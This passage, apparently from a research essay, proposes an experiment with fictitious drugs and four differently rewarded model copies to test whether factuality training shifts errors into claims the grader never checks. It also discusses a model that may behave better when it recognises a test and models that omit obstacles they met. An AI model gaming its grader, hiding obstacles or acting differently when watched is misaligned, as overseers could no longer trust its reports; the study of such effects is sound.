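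The fall in improper actions is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety report, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, improper actions may have fallen less in ordinary use than in tests.

To show displacement, OpenAI would need to train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for improper actions and one without, and compare how often each fails to mention an obstacle. It would also need to count omissions per obstacle encountered, because a model that attempts harder tasks will run into more obstacles.

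### An experiment that could settle the question

Neither Chen and colleagues' training study nor Amatya and colleagues' reproduction could show what happened to falsehoods in the sentences that VeriScore skips.

A better experiment could use invented evidence in which every fact is known. The researchers would write trial reports, drug labels and health statistics for fictitious drugs such as cavrelin, and decide in advance why each event happened. For instance, they might decide that emergency visits for migraine fell because clinics opened for longer, and include records that let a careful reader work this out. The model would search these documents to answer open questions such as "Is cavrelin worth trying?"

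The researchers would then train four copies of one model, with a different reward for each:

- *Copy A:* the grader checks citations, numbers and dates, but ignores causes and generalisations.
- *Copy B:* the grader checks causes and generalisations, but ignores citations, numbers and dates.
- *Copy C:* the grader checks everything against the full record.
- *Copy D:* the reward depends on format and length, not on accuracy.

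After training, annotators would compare every sentence, including advice and opinions, with the full record, without knowing which copy wrote it. They would count each kind of error per answer and per claim. A separate group of readers would say what they concluded from the answers, which would reveal misleading omissions.

If training displaces errors, copy A should make more causal errors than both the original model and copy D. If it makes about as many, only the checkable errors have fallen, and if it makes fewer, training has also improved claims that the grader never checked. Copy B tests the same idea in reverse. If its citations and numbers get worse while its causal claims improve, errors are moving to claims the grader doesn't check. If causal claims get worse in every copy, the likely cause is something all the training shares. Copy C would show how much of any problem disappears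 when the grader can see everything.

The experiment would be large but feasible. At the earlier estimate of about 770 causal claims per version, annotators would check 3,850 claims across the original model and the four copies. At ten minutes per claim, that would take about 640 hours, not including checks for other kinds of error. The total would be higher because claims in the same answer are not independent and each reward needs several training runs to rule out a chance result.

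The training would also have to raise the reward substantially, and the reward barely rose when Amatya and colleagues ran Chen and colleagues' method. The researchers should test the copies at several points during training. A model may first correct its easy errors and start to blur the others only when few easy ones are left, so a single test after a short run could miss displacement.

An important drawback of using an invented world is that the experiment would test how training affects the use of sources but not the recall of facts, because the model can know nothing about cavrelin except what it reads. To test recall, the researchers could ask the same four copies about real drugs and have experts check a random sample of the answers. This would cost far more per claim, but the sample could be much smaller if the researchers had already learned from the invented world which kinds of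 error to look for.
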